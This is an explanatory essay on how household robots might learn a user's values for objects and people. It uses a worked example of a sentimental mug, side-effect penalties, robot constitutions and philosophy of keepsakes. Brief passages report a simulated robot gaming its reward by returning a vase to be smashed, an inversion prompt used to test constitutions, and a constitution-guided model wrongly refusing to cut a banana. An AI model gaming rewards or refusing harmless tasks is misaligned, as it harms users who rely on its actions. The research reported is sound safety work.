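# How service robots can learn what an individual user values in objects and people

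## What a household robot must know about its user's values

A service robot does useful tasks for people in a home or similar setting, such as tidying, fetching or cleaning. Nearly all of this work involves handling things that belong to someone, and these can break, spill, go missing or get thrown away. People mind some of these losses far more than others, so the robot needs a way to work out which ones its user would mind, and how much.

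Prices give a robot a first estimate of what objects are worth to its user, but they can mislead. Suppose a woman named Maria asks her robot to clear a shelf that holds a chipped mug that would cost 2 euros to replace, a vase that cost 40 euros and a laptop that cost 1,200 euros. The mug belonged to Maria's late father, and she would pay up to 300 euros to keep it. She would save the laptop if she could save only one thing, but she would give up the vase for the mug without much thought. Psychologists and ordinary speakers both call the mug's extra worth sentimental value, meaning the worth an object has for someone because of its tie to a person, event or time in their life. Nobody could detect this value by examining the mug.

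### Features, weights and expected cost

The robot's arm can reach the vase by going straight across the shelf, close to the mug, or by swinging round from the other side. The planner, the software that chooses the robot's next action, has to pick one. Planners commonly calculate a penalty for each option and choose the one with the lowest penalty.

Features and weights make up that cost. A feature is a measurable aspect of what the robot does, such as the time a movement takes, its distance from a laptop or the chance that it breaks a mug. A weight is the number that fixes how much one feature counts against another. The planner multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

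cost = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The mug may or may not fall, so the planner accounts for breakage using the expected loss, which is the probability of breaking the mug times the size of the loss. In the formula above, that probability is the feature and the size of the loss is its weight.

One point represents a loss as bad as losing one euro. The short route has a 10% chance of breaking the mug. The detour carries no risk but takes longer, and the extra time counts as a loss of 0.5 points. If the planner uses the mug's shop price of 2 points, the expected loss on the short route is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points, which is less than 0.5, so the robot takes the short route. If the planner uses Maria's own figure of 300, the expected loss is 0.1 × 300 = 30 points, and the robot takes the detour. The table adds the vase and the laptop, assuming that a short route past either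 would be just as risky.

| Object beside the short route | Value in points | Expected loss at 10% risk | Cost of detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, at its shop price | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Short route |
| Mug, at Maria's value | 300 | 30 | 0.5 | Detour |
| Vase, at its price | 40 | 4 | 0.5 | Detour |
| Laptop, at its price | 1,200 | 120 | 0.5 | Detour |

A robot that works from prices keeps well away from the vase and the laptop but risks breaking the mug, the one thing on the shelf that Maria cannot replace. If the robot clears the shelf every week by the short route, with a 10% chance of breaking the mug each time, the mug is more likely than not to be broken by the seventh week (the chance that it survives seven passes is 0.9⁷, or about 48%).

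The robot does not need to know the exact figure of 300. It will go round the back if it values the mug at anything above 5 points, because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so an estimate of 30 would protect the mug as well as an estimate of 3,000. Precision starts to matter when the safe option carries a large penalty. Suppose the robot could reach the vase safely only by unloading the whole shelf first, with a penalty of 20 points. The threshold would then be 200, and a robot that valued the mug at 150 would take the short route against Maria's wishes.

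The 0.5 points for the detour are also a judgement. A clock measures the delay in seconds, but someone has to decide how many seconds a mug is worth. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey of the field, point out that this trade-off depends on what the user will tolerate, and that it is hard to make when the task and the damage are measured in different units. They also describe a method that needs no common unit. The designer puts the task first and sets a slack, which is the most performance the robot may give up to reduce damage. The robot then does as little damage as it can within the slack. On Maria's shelf, the robot takes the detour if the slack is 0.5 points or more. With a slack of 0.4, it takes the short route, whether the mug is worth 2 points or 300. Saisubramanian and colleagues rule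 the method out for safety-critical harm because the task always comes first. The same objection seems to apply to a keepsake, although it is not a safety matter.

### The side-effect problem

A broken mug is a side effect, meaning a change the robot causes that was not part of its task. The best-known statement of the problem is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which drew on earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents". It describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker than going round. The planner gives zero weight to anything the designer leaves out of the reward, including the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage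 walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise all such harms in advance. The paper suggests that the designer's instruction should be closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Maria's mug is a slightly different case from the one that worried Amodei and colleagues, in which the planner's list omits an object. The planner lists her mug at an accurate price, and the robot still breaks it. A longer list would fix the omission but wouldn't help Maria, because the price doesn't measure what the mug is worth to her.

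One proposed remedy, which needs no lists, is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings at all. In the crudest version, the penalty grows with the difference between the room now and the room at the start. A robot built this way would resist other people's changes as well as its own, so it might put back a book that Maria had just taken down. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. But a robot that stops dead while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive, so this version needs a careful definition of standing still.

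Even with a perfect measure of change, the robot would not know how to treat the things on Maria's shelf. Clearing the shelf is itself a change, and she asked for it. And if the kitchen cupboard holds a second mug of the same make as her father's, breaking either one changes the home by the same amount. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the general problem. They described side effects as a proxy for harm to people's interests, so there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The size of a change is a useful warning sign when the robot has no better information, but the robot has to learn Maria's interests in some other way.

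The same paper has an example about throwing things away that is more relevant here than the vase. A cleaning robot should bin things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as a stray sweet wrapper, and put aside things that might, such as a stray phone. It can check by asking people whether they have lost anything, though perhaps not very often. A phone is easy to recognise as somebody's property, but a chipped mug at the back of a shelf looks much more like rubbish.

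### Knowledge of the object, the person and the situation

When a robot breaks something its user cared about, it may have lacked information about the object, the person or the situation. Each gap affects a different part of the robot's calculation, and filling one may not help with the others.

Knowledge of the object covers what it is and how it behaves, for example that the mug is ceramic and top-heavy, and that a crack runs down from the chip. The robot uses most of this knowledge to estimate the probability of breakage. A robot that mistakes the mug for plastic might put that probability at 0.1% instead of 10%. Even with Maria's figure of 300 in its planner, it would then compute an expected loss of 0.3 points and take the short route. Better cameras and more practice with crockery would help here. Better cameras and more practice would also help with many of the accidents that Saisubramanian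 and colleagues collect, such as the robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it continued cleaning. Designers can tell that the owner wouldn't want this without asking.

With the mug, the robot instead lacks knowledge of Maria. A neighbour might throw the same mug out and be right to. Saisubramanian and colleagues list violated preferences among the main sources of side effects, and note how hard it is to encode preferences that vary between individuals and cultures. They also distinguish detecting a change from recognising it as damage. A robot may detect the scratch it has just made on a wall without knowing that anyone objects to scratches, and so may well make another. More sensors will not fix this, because the evidence has to come from Maria. She can state what matters to her, or the robot can estimate her weights from her choices,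 corrections and habits.

Until such evidence arrives, the robot can allow for its own ignorance. Amodei and colleagues suggested a robot that is uncertain about the right objective and assumes that an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. Even a robot that knows nothing about Maria can apply a simple version of this idea to the shelf if its designers have told it that one chipped mug in fifty is a keepsake worth 300 points and the rest are worth 2. The average value is then 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 300, or about 8 points. That is above the 5 points at which the detour becomes worthwhile, so the robot takes it. This works because the detour takes little effort. If protecting the mug meant unloading the whole shelf, at a loss of 20 points, the robot would have to think the mug was about two-thirds likely to be a keepsake, and for that it would need to know something about Maria.

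Context is the set of facts about the current situation that change how much a feature or an object matters. Suppose the mug is full of coffee and stands next to a laptop that Maria values at 1,200 points. If the short route has a 10% chance of tipping the mug over, and half of all spills would ruin the laptop, the expected loss from the laptop alone is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 60 points. The robot should then take the detour even if the mug came from the supermarket. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot did not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. Context can also favor the short route. If guests are at the door and Maria would count the same delay as 50 points, a short route with an expected loss of 30 points is the better choice by her own values.

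Some accidents involve more than one kind of mistake. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. It had mistaken her hair for dust, which is an error about an object. But Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that the fault came to light only after the product reached Asia, so it was also a failure to allow for the situations in which people would use the robot.

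### Home robots in late 2026

Robots that might have to deal with Maria's shelf are now on sale or in trials. Weave Robotics sells Isaac 1, a wheeled robot that folds laundry and tidies up, for $7,999, according to The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers*. 1X planned to deliver its humanoid NEO to the first private customers by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In trials during the autumn, Sunday's robot Memo folded 1,860 garments in 20 homes and needed no remote operator for 99.8% of its working time, as 周 reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (2026). Human pilots remotely steer Tau Robotics' cleaning robots through San Francisco homes.

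Laundry is a low-risk first task for a household robot because dropping a shirt doesn't damage it. General cleaning is riskier. On one of Tau's visits, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over even with a person controlling it, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Owners could express some of their priorities through "no go" zones, parts of the home that 1X has promised NEO will never enter, according to The Robot Report. Maria could put her shelf in one, which would protect the mug but also prevent NEO from clearing the shelf.

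Robots still struggle to tidy a home without a human controlling them. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot software in 50 simulated household layouts based on a real home. In the tidying scenario, the robot got no list of tasks and had to work out what needed doing. The best system reached a progress score of 20.7 out of 100. The planners often picked sensible tasks, but the robots then got stuck repeating the same failed movement.

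A separate test in the same benchmark is closer to Maria's problem. The robot had to touch the object that matched a stated preference or rule, such as the drink a particular user would like. Models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements mostly did about as well as guessing. Systems in which a general-purpose AI agent did the planning scored between 38 and 80 out of 100. The robots were given the relevant preference with the task, so they did not have to discover it.

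Making a robot less clumsy can put the mug at greater risk. Suppose an early model has a 30% chance of breaking the mug on the short route. Even at the shop price of 2 points, the expected loss is 0.6 points, which is more than the penalty for the detour, so the robot goes round. Its makers then improve the arm until the risk falls to 10%. The planner still uses the shop price, so the expected loss drops to 0.2 points, which is less than the detour penalty, and the robot starts taking the short route. The mug, which was in no danger before the upgrade, now has a one in ten chance of breaking every time Maria asks for a clear shelf.

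## Fixed value scales and the four assumptions behind them

A value scale assigns each object or person a number or rank for how much harm to it matters. The scale is fixed if someone other than the user sets it before the robot enters the home. One example is the shop prices that caused the planner's error on Maria's shelf. A fixed scale is a function v from categories to numbers or ranks, for example v(mug) = 2 and v(laptop) = 1,200. A category is a class of things, such as mugs in general, while an instance is one particular thing, such as the mug that belonged to Maria's father. Because v takes only the category as input, it gives every mug the same value, regardless of who owns it or what is happening in the room.

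### Kinds of fixed scale

Price, or the cost of a replacement, is the easiest scale to build because shops publish it. It also fits the way people treat many of their things. McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel (2003), in *The Limits of Fungibility*, found that people considered an offer to buy an object routine if its owner had acquired it in an ordinary market transaction. Maria's vase may well be such an object.

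A strict order uses ranks instead of numbers, and no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh a higher-ranked one. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect humans from harm, then to obey humans, then to preserve itself. The only property the laws mention is the robot, though people often remember them as putting people before property. They protect Maria's mug only if she orders the robot to be careful with it, and a visitor could order the robot to smash it. Asimov saw this difficulty himself. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* recalls his story *The Bicentennial Man*, in which bullies order a robot to take himself apart and the laws leave him no way to refuse.

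In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) proposed a full numerical scale for a household robot that would choose whichever action was best for its user's health. The scale runs from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for optimal vital signs, and a fever of 104°F might score −800. Cloos argued that these figures are not arbitrary, because healthy vital signs are much the same for all humans. The user's answers to a medical questionnaire help the robot estimate that person's risks, but death scores −1,000 for everyone. Objects count only through their effects on health. The robot gets a negative reward for spraying cleaning fluid on fruit, because someone might eat it, but breaking Maria's mug would score zero unless the pieces hurt someone. Cloos planned a later version that would also measure pleasure and pain, and that robot might register her distress.

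The penalty for changing the surroundings, which Amodei and colleagues discussed in general terms, also has an exact version. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d measures the change the robot has made, and β is its weight. To find d, the robot considers every state the world could be in and works out how easily it could still bring each one about, from 0 (impossible) to 1. It compares these figures with what they would have been if it had done nothing instead of its last action. The average drop is d:

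d = (1/N) × sum over all N states of max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability now, 0)

Suppose the world consists of two mugs of the same make, one from Maria's father and one from the supermarket, and each is either whole or broken. That gives four possible states, all of which the robot can reach while both mugs are whole. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the two states in which that mug is whole, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both at once, it can no longer reach three of the states, so d = 0.75. The penalty therefore grows with the damage, an advantage over a simpler measure that gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase or a hundred. But d is 0.5 whichever mug breaks, because every state has the same weight of 1/N.

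Measuring only the effect of the robot's last action also gives it no reason to resist other people's changes, such as Maria taking down a book. It prevents another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in a small simulated world. A robot that compared the world with one in which it had never acted earned a reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. The improved penalty avoided this. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight for each state, learned from human feedback. If the feedback came from Maria, the scale would no longer be fixed.

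In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a robot constitution, which is a set of written rules, into the prompt of a vision-language model. Such a model takes in images and text and often serves as a robot's planner. They had AI models edit photographs of real homes and offices to add hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table, and then write rules to prevent the resulting accidents. One constitution includes the rule "I should respect the privacy and property of others." The same process produced a set of test questions, the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on hospital records of injuries. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, and the model has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable.

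The best constitution matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, averaged over two very different tests. In ordinary use, the model scored 87.7% with the constitution and 83.6% without one. In the other test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution if it had one. The model then scored 80.9% with the constitution and 33.6% without one. The constitution therefore helped most when the model's own judgement had gone wrong. Even the smaller gain in ordinary use is hard to interpret, because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question.

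Some lists of values are meant for designers, and a planner could not use them directly. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) drew values from 43 papers, selected from 734, and asked two groups of technology ethicists to revise them. The resulting web tool, the *HRI Value Compass*, has eight values, including privacy, dignity and welfare, divided into 26 topics. None of the topics is about the user's belongings, perhaps because the review excluded service robots. The closest is a warning about robots that do not fit their users' preferences and habits. The Compass might prompt a designer to think about privacy, but it has no numbers or ranking that a robot could use to weigh privacy against an object such as a mug. The papers also came from authors in North America and Western Europe, and Abbo and colleagues call the review's perspective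 Western-centric.

### One value for every mug, user and situation

A robot that relies solely on a price list to value Maria's belongings makes four assumptions: that one number fits everything in a category, that it fits every user, that it fits every situation, and that enough of one good can make up for the loss of any other. A strict order doesn't require the fourth assumption, and a constitution can partly account for the situation because the model interprets the rules. None of the scales that a planner could use accounts for what Maria in particular cares about.

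Giving every mug the same value doesn't work for Maria's two mugs. If that value is the shop price, the robot won't take enough care with her father's mug. If it is 300, the robot will be too careful with the other one, and would lose 20 points unloading a whole shelf to avoid a 10% chance of breaking a mug that Maria could replace for 2 euros. Narrower categories, such as "chipped mugs", help a little, but the robot would need the category "mugs that belonged to Maria's father", which has one member and which no manufacturer could have listed in advance.

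The neighbour who would throw out the chipped mug shows that one number does not suit every user. Sentimental value is the main reason people differ in this way. The anthropologist Igor Kopytoff observed in *The cultural biography of things* (1986) that one person may see a thing as a commodity while another sees it as something else. Benchmarks tend to hide such differences. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as desirable varies between individuals, but they chose a single correct answer by vote. Most voters would probably disagree with Maria about a chipped mug at the back of a shelf.

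Values also change with the situation. If Maria puts the vase out for recycling on Monday, its price is still 40 euros, but she no longer minds if it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. In their scheme, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Written rules can also be wrong for the situation. Sermanet and colleagues used a model to check instructions during live video calls, and in one call it flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, because eggs are living things. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana a plain mistake and the egg a moral question on which people disagree.

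### Losses that people refuse to trade

The planner's formula turns everything into points and adds them up, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. At 0.5 points per detour, sparing Maria 600 detours is worth as much as keeping her father's mug. She might accept this, since she has put a figure on the mug. But suppose the shelf also holds an urn with her father's ashes. Maria may refuse to say what the urn is worth in euros and may feel that no amount of saved time could make up for losing it.

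Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Some comparisons, such as apples with oranges, are merely difficult. Joseph Raz described a deeper kind, constitutive incommensurability, in which refusing to compare is part of what it means to hold the value. On this view, someone who names a price for a friendship is no longer acting as a friend. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) used this idea to predict how people would react to what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value such as a life against an ordinary one such as money.

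First, 127 undergraduates from campus political groups judged five everyday transactions, such as buying a house or paying a cleaner, and nine taboo ones, including the sale of body parts, votes and adoption rights. On a scale of 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the everyday ones. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were all outraged by the taboo transactions, but libertarians hardly minded them.

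In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could save Johnny, a five-year-old in need of a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the other version, which Tetlock and colleagues called a tragic trade-off, saving Johnny meant letting another boy die because there was only one liver. The experimenters also varied Robert's decision and whether he found it easy and quick or difficult and slow.

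| Robert's decision | Outrage if quick (1–7) | Outrage if slow (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, spends the $1,000,000 | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny, another boy dies | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy, Johnny dies | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for taking longer to choose between two children, but worse of him for taking longer to choose between a child and money, even if he saved the child in the end. They seem to have objected to his weighing a child against money at all, as the theory predicts.

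Robert's case involves a human and a child's life, so it is far from that of a robot handling the objects on Maria's shelf. The experiments by McGraw and colleagues are closer. People were distressed by offers to buy objects they had acquired through non-market relationships, such as sharing within a family, and gave erratically high valuations. A planner can't do much with Maria's figure for a keepsake if it is 300 euros one day and 5,000 the next. Asking her for a figure may also upset her. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, report that people find it morally offensive to be asked what their children or acts of friendship are worth in money.

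Still, people make more of these trades than they admit. Maria, for example, keeps the urn on an open shelf, although a bank vault would be safer. Tetlock and colleagues caution that a community may declare a value infinite while its members act otherwise. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) adds that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

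Giving the urn an infinite value would not help either. The expected loss would be infinite whether the chance of breaking it was 10% or 0.001%, so the planner would rate a careless route and a careful one as equally bad. A large finite value would work better, as would a rule such as "never touch the urn". But a manufacturer cannot write that rule for every home, because people disagree about which things are priceless, as the libertarian students showed.

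### The case for fixed scales

Despite these problems, a fixed scale has practical advantages over a personal one. An owner or inspector can read it and know roughly what to expect in any home. Sermanet and colleagues make this case for written constitutions, which people can check and amend and which can supply safety knowledge a small, fast model may lack. Their model could also cite the rule behind a refusal. But written rules don't guarantee predictable behavior. The model that refused to let someone cut a banana in one video call had allowed it in another.

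A manufacturer can also test a fixed scale before selling the robot, because the right answers are the same for every buyer. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced a successor to the ASIMOV benchmark, treats such tests as a step towards meeting the industrial standards that grade how reliable a safety function must be. Robots need this testing, because AI agents refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions in a 2024 test in simulated homes, cited in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). A laboratory could not run an equivalent test of whether a robot will respect Maria's feelings about a mug without asking Maria. Even on fixed rules, a good score may not mean much. Cui, Zhao and colleagues argue in *EmbodiSafety* (2026) that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands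 a hazard. Their benchmark includes 540 tasks that assess safety over a longer period.

Fixed scales save users a lot of work. If Maria owned 500 things and spent 20 seconds valuing each one, she would need nearly three hours. Most of her answers wouldn't change what the robot does, because it takes the detour for anything worth more than 5 points.

The remaining argument is that people agree more than the counterexamples suggest. *Robot Be Good* acknowledges that nobody has found ethical principles that everyone accepts, but argues that most ethicists would agree about most of the particular situations in which a robot is likely to work. It also argues that machines should not make decisions on their own where ethicists would disagree.

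Some evidence suggests that people share priorities in the home. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, Ciupinska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) had the humanoid robot iCub describe 30 household scenarios to participants. In each one, an action violated privacy, freedom or a social norm to some degree, and participants said whether they agreed with the action. They tolerated violations of freedom most and violations of social norms least, with privacy in between. They took longer to answer as the violations became more severe. The order of tolerance was the same when a human took the robot's place.

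This result supports a default ranking of the three values, but it doesn't show that each participant shared the average ranking. The scenarios were also about conduct, so they provide little evidence of how people value their belongings. When participants explained why they had rejected an action, one of their concerns was that the robot should follow household norms. People can agree on this and still have different rules at home, such as a rule in one household that nobody touches the chipped mug.

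A smaller experiment found strong agreement on some dilemmas and an almost even split on another. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had a robotic head tell 30 students about dilemmas that other robots had faced. Twenty-eight wanted a childcare robot to enforce a parent's ban on a film, and 27 wanted a shopping robot to return 10 euros that a cashier had handed over by mistake, rather than donate it to an orphanage. But they split 16 to 14 on whether a robot should lie to a man with a weak heart to make him exercise. Cloos's health scale would favour the lie, because it gives no value to the man's trust.

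Wächter and Lindner also estimated how much blame a robot would receive over four dilemmas. A robot that always maximised the total benefit would receive 215 points, compared with 60 for one that followed familiar rules such as "do not lie". The comparison is rough, since the researchers chose the rules themselves and had to decide what counted as the greatest benefit. Still, it suggests that people may prefer a robot that keeps to agreements over one that calculates the best outcome, at least in everyday cases. The students agreed most when a parent's instruction or another person's money was at stake, and a manufacturer could reasonably build in those priorities.

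### Defaults and floors

A fixed scale is useful as a source of defaults, which are values the robot uses until it learns something better about its user. Shop prices would be adequate defaults for Maria's vase and laptop. For the mug, the previous section's estimate of 8 points is a better default than the price of 2, because it allows for the chance that any old mug is a keepsake. Sermanet and colleagues intend their constitutions as starting points of this kind, to which users can add or remove rules. The vision-language models that control many robots also have default values, whether or not anyone chose them.

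A fixed scale can also serve as a floor, a minimum level of protection that the user's own settings cannot lower. Serious injury to people is the obvious candidate. But a high number for injuries is not enough to create a floor, because the user can give an object a higher one. Suppose the manufacturer sets a serious injury at 1 million points, and Maria sets the urn at 50 million because she considers it priceless. The robot would then knock a guest down the stairs to catch the urn.

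To prevent this, the planner has to apply the floor first, discarding every action whose chance of seriously injuring someone is above a set limit. It then uses Maria's values to choose among the rest. This keeps the part of Asimov's order that puts people first. The limit has to be slightly above zero because a robot that moves around people always carries some risk of hurting them. With a limit of zero, it could never clear a shelf while Maria was in the room.

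Maria can remove some rules, but she must not be able to remove those in the floor. Which rules belong there depends on the building. Sermanet and colleagues note that factory robots might be required to freeze whenever a person comes near, while hospital robots may need to keep working close to patients. A home is more like a hospital in this respect, but it may also have children in it, so its floor would need rules about who may be handed a knife or a bottle of pills.

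## What sentimental value is and how it changes an object's worth

The shop price is an adequate default estimate of an ordinary vase's worth because another vase of the same kind would do just as well. A keepsake's worth depends on where it has been and who has held it, which a robot cannot look up in a catalogue. Philosophers have tried to identify which facts about an object's past give it sentimental value. Psychologists have studied how people react when someone offers them a perfect copy, a photograph or money instead of the object.

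### Definitions

Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, counts an object as sentimentally valuable if and only if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain relational properties. A relational property concerns an object's connections to other things, such as the fact that somebody's father drank from a mug. The relevant connections are to a person or animal that owned, used, gave or received the object within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love, or to a significant experience during which someone acquired or used it. Fletcher admits that the definition leaves some cases open and does not explain why such connections create sentimental value only sometimes.

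A father's mug can be valuable for its own sake even if all of that value comes from its relations to other things, as with a war memorial or the pen Shakespeare wrote with. G. E. Moore's older theory of value did not allow for this. It divided value into intrinsic value, which depends only on what a thing is like in itself, and instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else. A keepsake would then be valuable only as a means, since an identical object from a shop would lack its value. Christine Korsgaard later pointed out that Moore had merged the question of whether a thing is valuable as a means or for its own sake with the separate question of whether its value comes from its own make-up or from its relations.

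Anthony Hatzimoysis wrote about sentimental value in 2003, using examples such as broken ivory combs and sea pebbles, which people treasure although they serve no purpose. Korsgaard's examples were useful things, such as enamelled frying pans that a cook might choose partly for their own sake. Hatzimoysis worried that a theory based on such examples would make this kind of value depend on usefulness and so exclude the comb. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, objected that this misread Korsgaard, who did not claim that everything valuable for its own sake must also be useful. On either reading, some of the things a household robot's user treasures most are likely to be broken or useless.

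Fletcher offers two tests which suggest that a keepsake is more than a means to pleasant memories. If it were only that, a robot that broke one could make up for the loss with anything that brought back the same memories. First, if a sweater mattered only for the comfort it gives, its owner should gladly swap it for a better source of comfort, but people refuse such swaps. Second, people who give up a keepsake for some large benefit can reasonably regret it, although someone who had exchanged less of a good for more of it would have nothing to regret. People also keep the belongings of dead relatives while knowing that they would be less unhappy without these things.

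*On Sentimental Value* (2025), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives a broader version of the sceptic's view. Keepsakes may help people understand themselves and remember what matters to them, and a painful keepsake can do both. Fletcher considers the similar proposal that keepsakes are a way to honour the dead. But someone might sell a late relative's watch to fund that relative's favourite charity and still feel the loss of the watch, even though the donation honours the relative more than keeping it would. Fletcher concedes that no argument settles the matter. The robot's designers can still rely on the refusals and the regret, whatever explains them.

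In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. One ground for this bias is personal value, which a thing has because of its special relation to a particular person. Cohen's example was his pencil eraser, which he was attached to even though, as *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) notes, he did not think it especially valuable. Personal value is broader than Fletcher's notion because it requires neither a loved one nor a great occasion. It is also safer for a robot to use, since throwing out the eraser would have upset Cohen whichever definition is right.

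Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expressed the bias as a formula. A replacement y should take the place of an existing object x only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y stand for the value each object has in itself, and Δ(x) is the extra value that x has because it is the particular thing already there. If the old eraser is worth 1 point in itself and its extra value is 3, replacing it is justified only if the new eraser is worth more than 4. Bader doubted that this works, because the new object also gains extra value once it exists, which may cancel the bias toward the old one. This is mostly not a problem for keepsakes, since a new eraser has no history with its owner when it arrives. Bader preferred to think of irreplaceable things as having a status that people must respect. A planner would represent that status with something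 closer to a rule than to a larger number.

### Copies, forgotten heirlooms and gifts from former partners

An exact copy of the father's mug would have the same weight, colour and chip, but the father would never have drunk from it. The copy would therefore have no sentimental value on Fletcher's definition, and it would lack the kind of special relation to the daughter that interested Cohen.

But two objects can share a history. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who loses a dress that belonged to Princess Diana in acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable. It is not obvious that this person has much to regret. Windsor, in *Keepsakes*, makes a similar point about two old prints of a photograph of one's grandfather. If they date from the same day and have been in the same album ever since, either could replace the other, even though nobody could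 reproduce such a print today. If Maria's father had used two matching mugs on alternate days, she would probably mind the first breakage much less than the second.

A forgotten heirloom is a harder case. Suppose a woman inherited a brooch from her grandmother, put it in a box in the attic and has not thought about it for twenty years. Fletcher's definition depends on an object's past, so the brooch can keep its sentimental value even though she feels nothing about it. Windsor also holds that a keepsake's value does not depend on the experience it gives. People leave wedding dresses at the back of wardrobes and might hesitate to throw them away even if they could never see them again.

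Quigley's account gives less reason to protect the brooch. It bases attachment on familiarity, which grows through routine contact and requires some attention. A person absorbed in work might therefore live in a house for years without becoming attached to it. The article *Touching the Good* (2025) proposes that a value is significant to people when it is manifest in their lives or their lives are manifest in it. A brooch in a forgotten box seems to be a borderline case under that proposal.

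A robot clearing the attic only has to predict how the woman would react if she learned the brooch was gone, rather than settle this question. Many people would be upset to lose an heirloom they had not thought about for years. Dust on the box is therefore weak evidence of how she would react, which is a problem for any method that infers value from use.

Fletcher argues that a gift from a former partner can keep its sentimental value after the relationship ends, even if the two people have become indifferent to each other or feel some dislike. The sentiment has to exist for the value to arise, but it does not have to last. Another owner might be glad to get rid of the same gift, so a robot could not tell from the date of a break-up whether the owner still values it.

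Some philosophers limit which keepsakes can have sentimental value. According to Levi Tenen, there is reason to value a keepsake for its own sake when love or admiration for the person associated with it is warranted. The Blog of the APA gives the counterexample of Jeanne, who treasures mementoes of someone who does not deserve her love. On Tenen's account they would have no sentimental value, however much they matter to her. Fletcher also accepts that people can be too attached to something, as when they stay in a house they cannot afford. Jeanne's friends might question her attachment, but a tidying robot should not throw out her letters on the grounds that the man who wrote them does not deserve her love. Clutter that endangers someone is a separate problem about the limits of the user's authority.

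### Price, use, beauty, habit and ownership

An object with sentimental value may also be expensive, useful or beautiful, but those qualities don't explain its sentimental value. A grandmother's necklace may be made of gold, but as an essay on the Blog of the APA points out, the same necklace in a shop would have no sentimental value. The essay also mentions a study that asked people which three things they would save from a burning house once everyone was safe. Many chose practical items such as papers, money and computers, but about a third of the answers were sentimental items. An object can also gain sentimental value without changing physically. Windsor observes that the fridge magnets in a gift shop are interchangeable until somebody buys one to remember a holiday.

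Habit is harder to separate from sentimental value. Someone may use the same mug every morning only because it is at the front of the cupboard. If it breaks, they will miss it for a few days and then get used to another. Quigley sees no sharp boundary between habit and sentimental value, because people come to rely on the place familiar things have in their lives, and losing one generally brings grief and a period of transition before they are open to a replacement. How long this takes might be the most useful measure for a robot. A new mug can take over a morning routine within a week or two, but it can't replace the history of a mug that belonged to the user's father.

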